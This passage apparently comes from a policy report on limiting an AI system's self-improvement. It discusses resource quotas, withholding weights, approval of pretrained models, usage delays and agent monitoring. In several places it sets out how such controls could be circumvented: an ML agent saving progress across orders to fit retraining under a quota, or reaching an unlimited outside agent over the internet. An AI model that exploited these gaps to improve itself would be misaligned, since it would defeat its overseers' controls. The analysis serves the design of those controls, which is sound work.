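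The frameworks make some allowance for what other developers have released. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The adjustment would change OpenAI's safeguards but not its assessment of whether its model has the capability.

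When the caller's contribution is small, it is also the quantity that takes the most work to measure, because telling it apart from chance takes thousands of attempts. The company would have to repeat the comparison whenever the ML agent improved.

### Limiting requests and resources

The company can limit what the system may request and what the ML agent may use, so that it doesn't have to decide exactly what the system is capable of. It could cap the number of requests and processor-hours, keep the system's weights and records away from the agent, and require approval for any pretrained model the agent starts from. The restriction then consists of limits that the company can check using access permissions, bills and logs.

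Anthropic recently adopted a limit of this type. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days but argued that even a short delay would keep a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. The waiting period restricts when people may use the model for this purpose, not what the model can do. Checking how a model is used is easier than checking whether it could improve AI.

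A computing quota alone would not allow stability predictors while preventing self-improvement. Suppose the company allows three processor-hours per model and fifty models a week, or 150 processor-hours in total. O'Brien and colleagues' retraining took about 34 processor-hours. If the ML agent could save its progress between orders, it could do that much retraining in twelve orders, and the weekly quota would cover four such retrainings.

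The quota would be much more effective against training a successor from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues used about 1,800 times as much text to train their original models. With the same processor time per token, that would take about 61,000 processor-hours, or nearly eight years at 150 a week. So the company needs restrictions on weights, past outputs and general models to prevent retraining, and a quota to prevent a much larger project such as training from scratch.

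These restrictions reduce performance, because an existing model is often the best starting point for a new one. The company could approve a few small models that cover only crystals or images, but someone would have to examine each one. The company would also need to monitor the agent's work. In OpenAI's case, which involves far more capable models, new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost, according to Constantin.

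The limits apply only to resources the company controls. If the system can send messages over the internet, it may find another ML agent with no quota, which is why the online arrangement fails in the table. Fixed limits also become less strict as methods improve. If a new technique halved the computing power needed to train a model, 150 processor-hours would allow twice as much training, so the company would have to lower the quota to keep the restriction equally strict.
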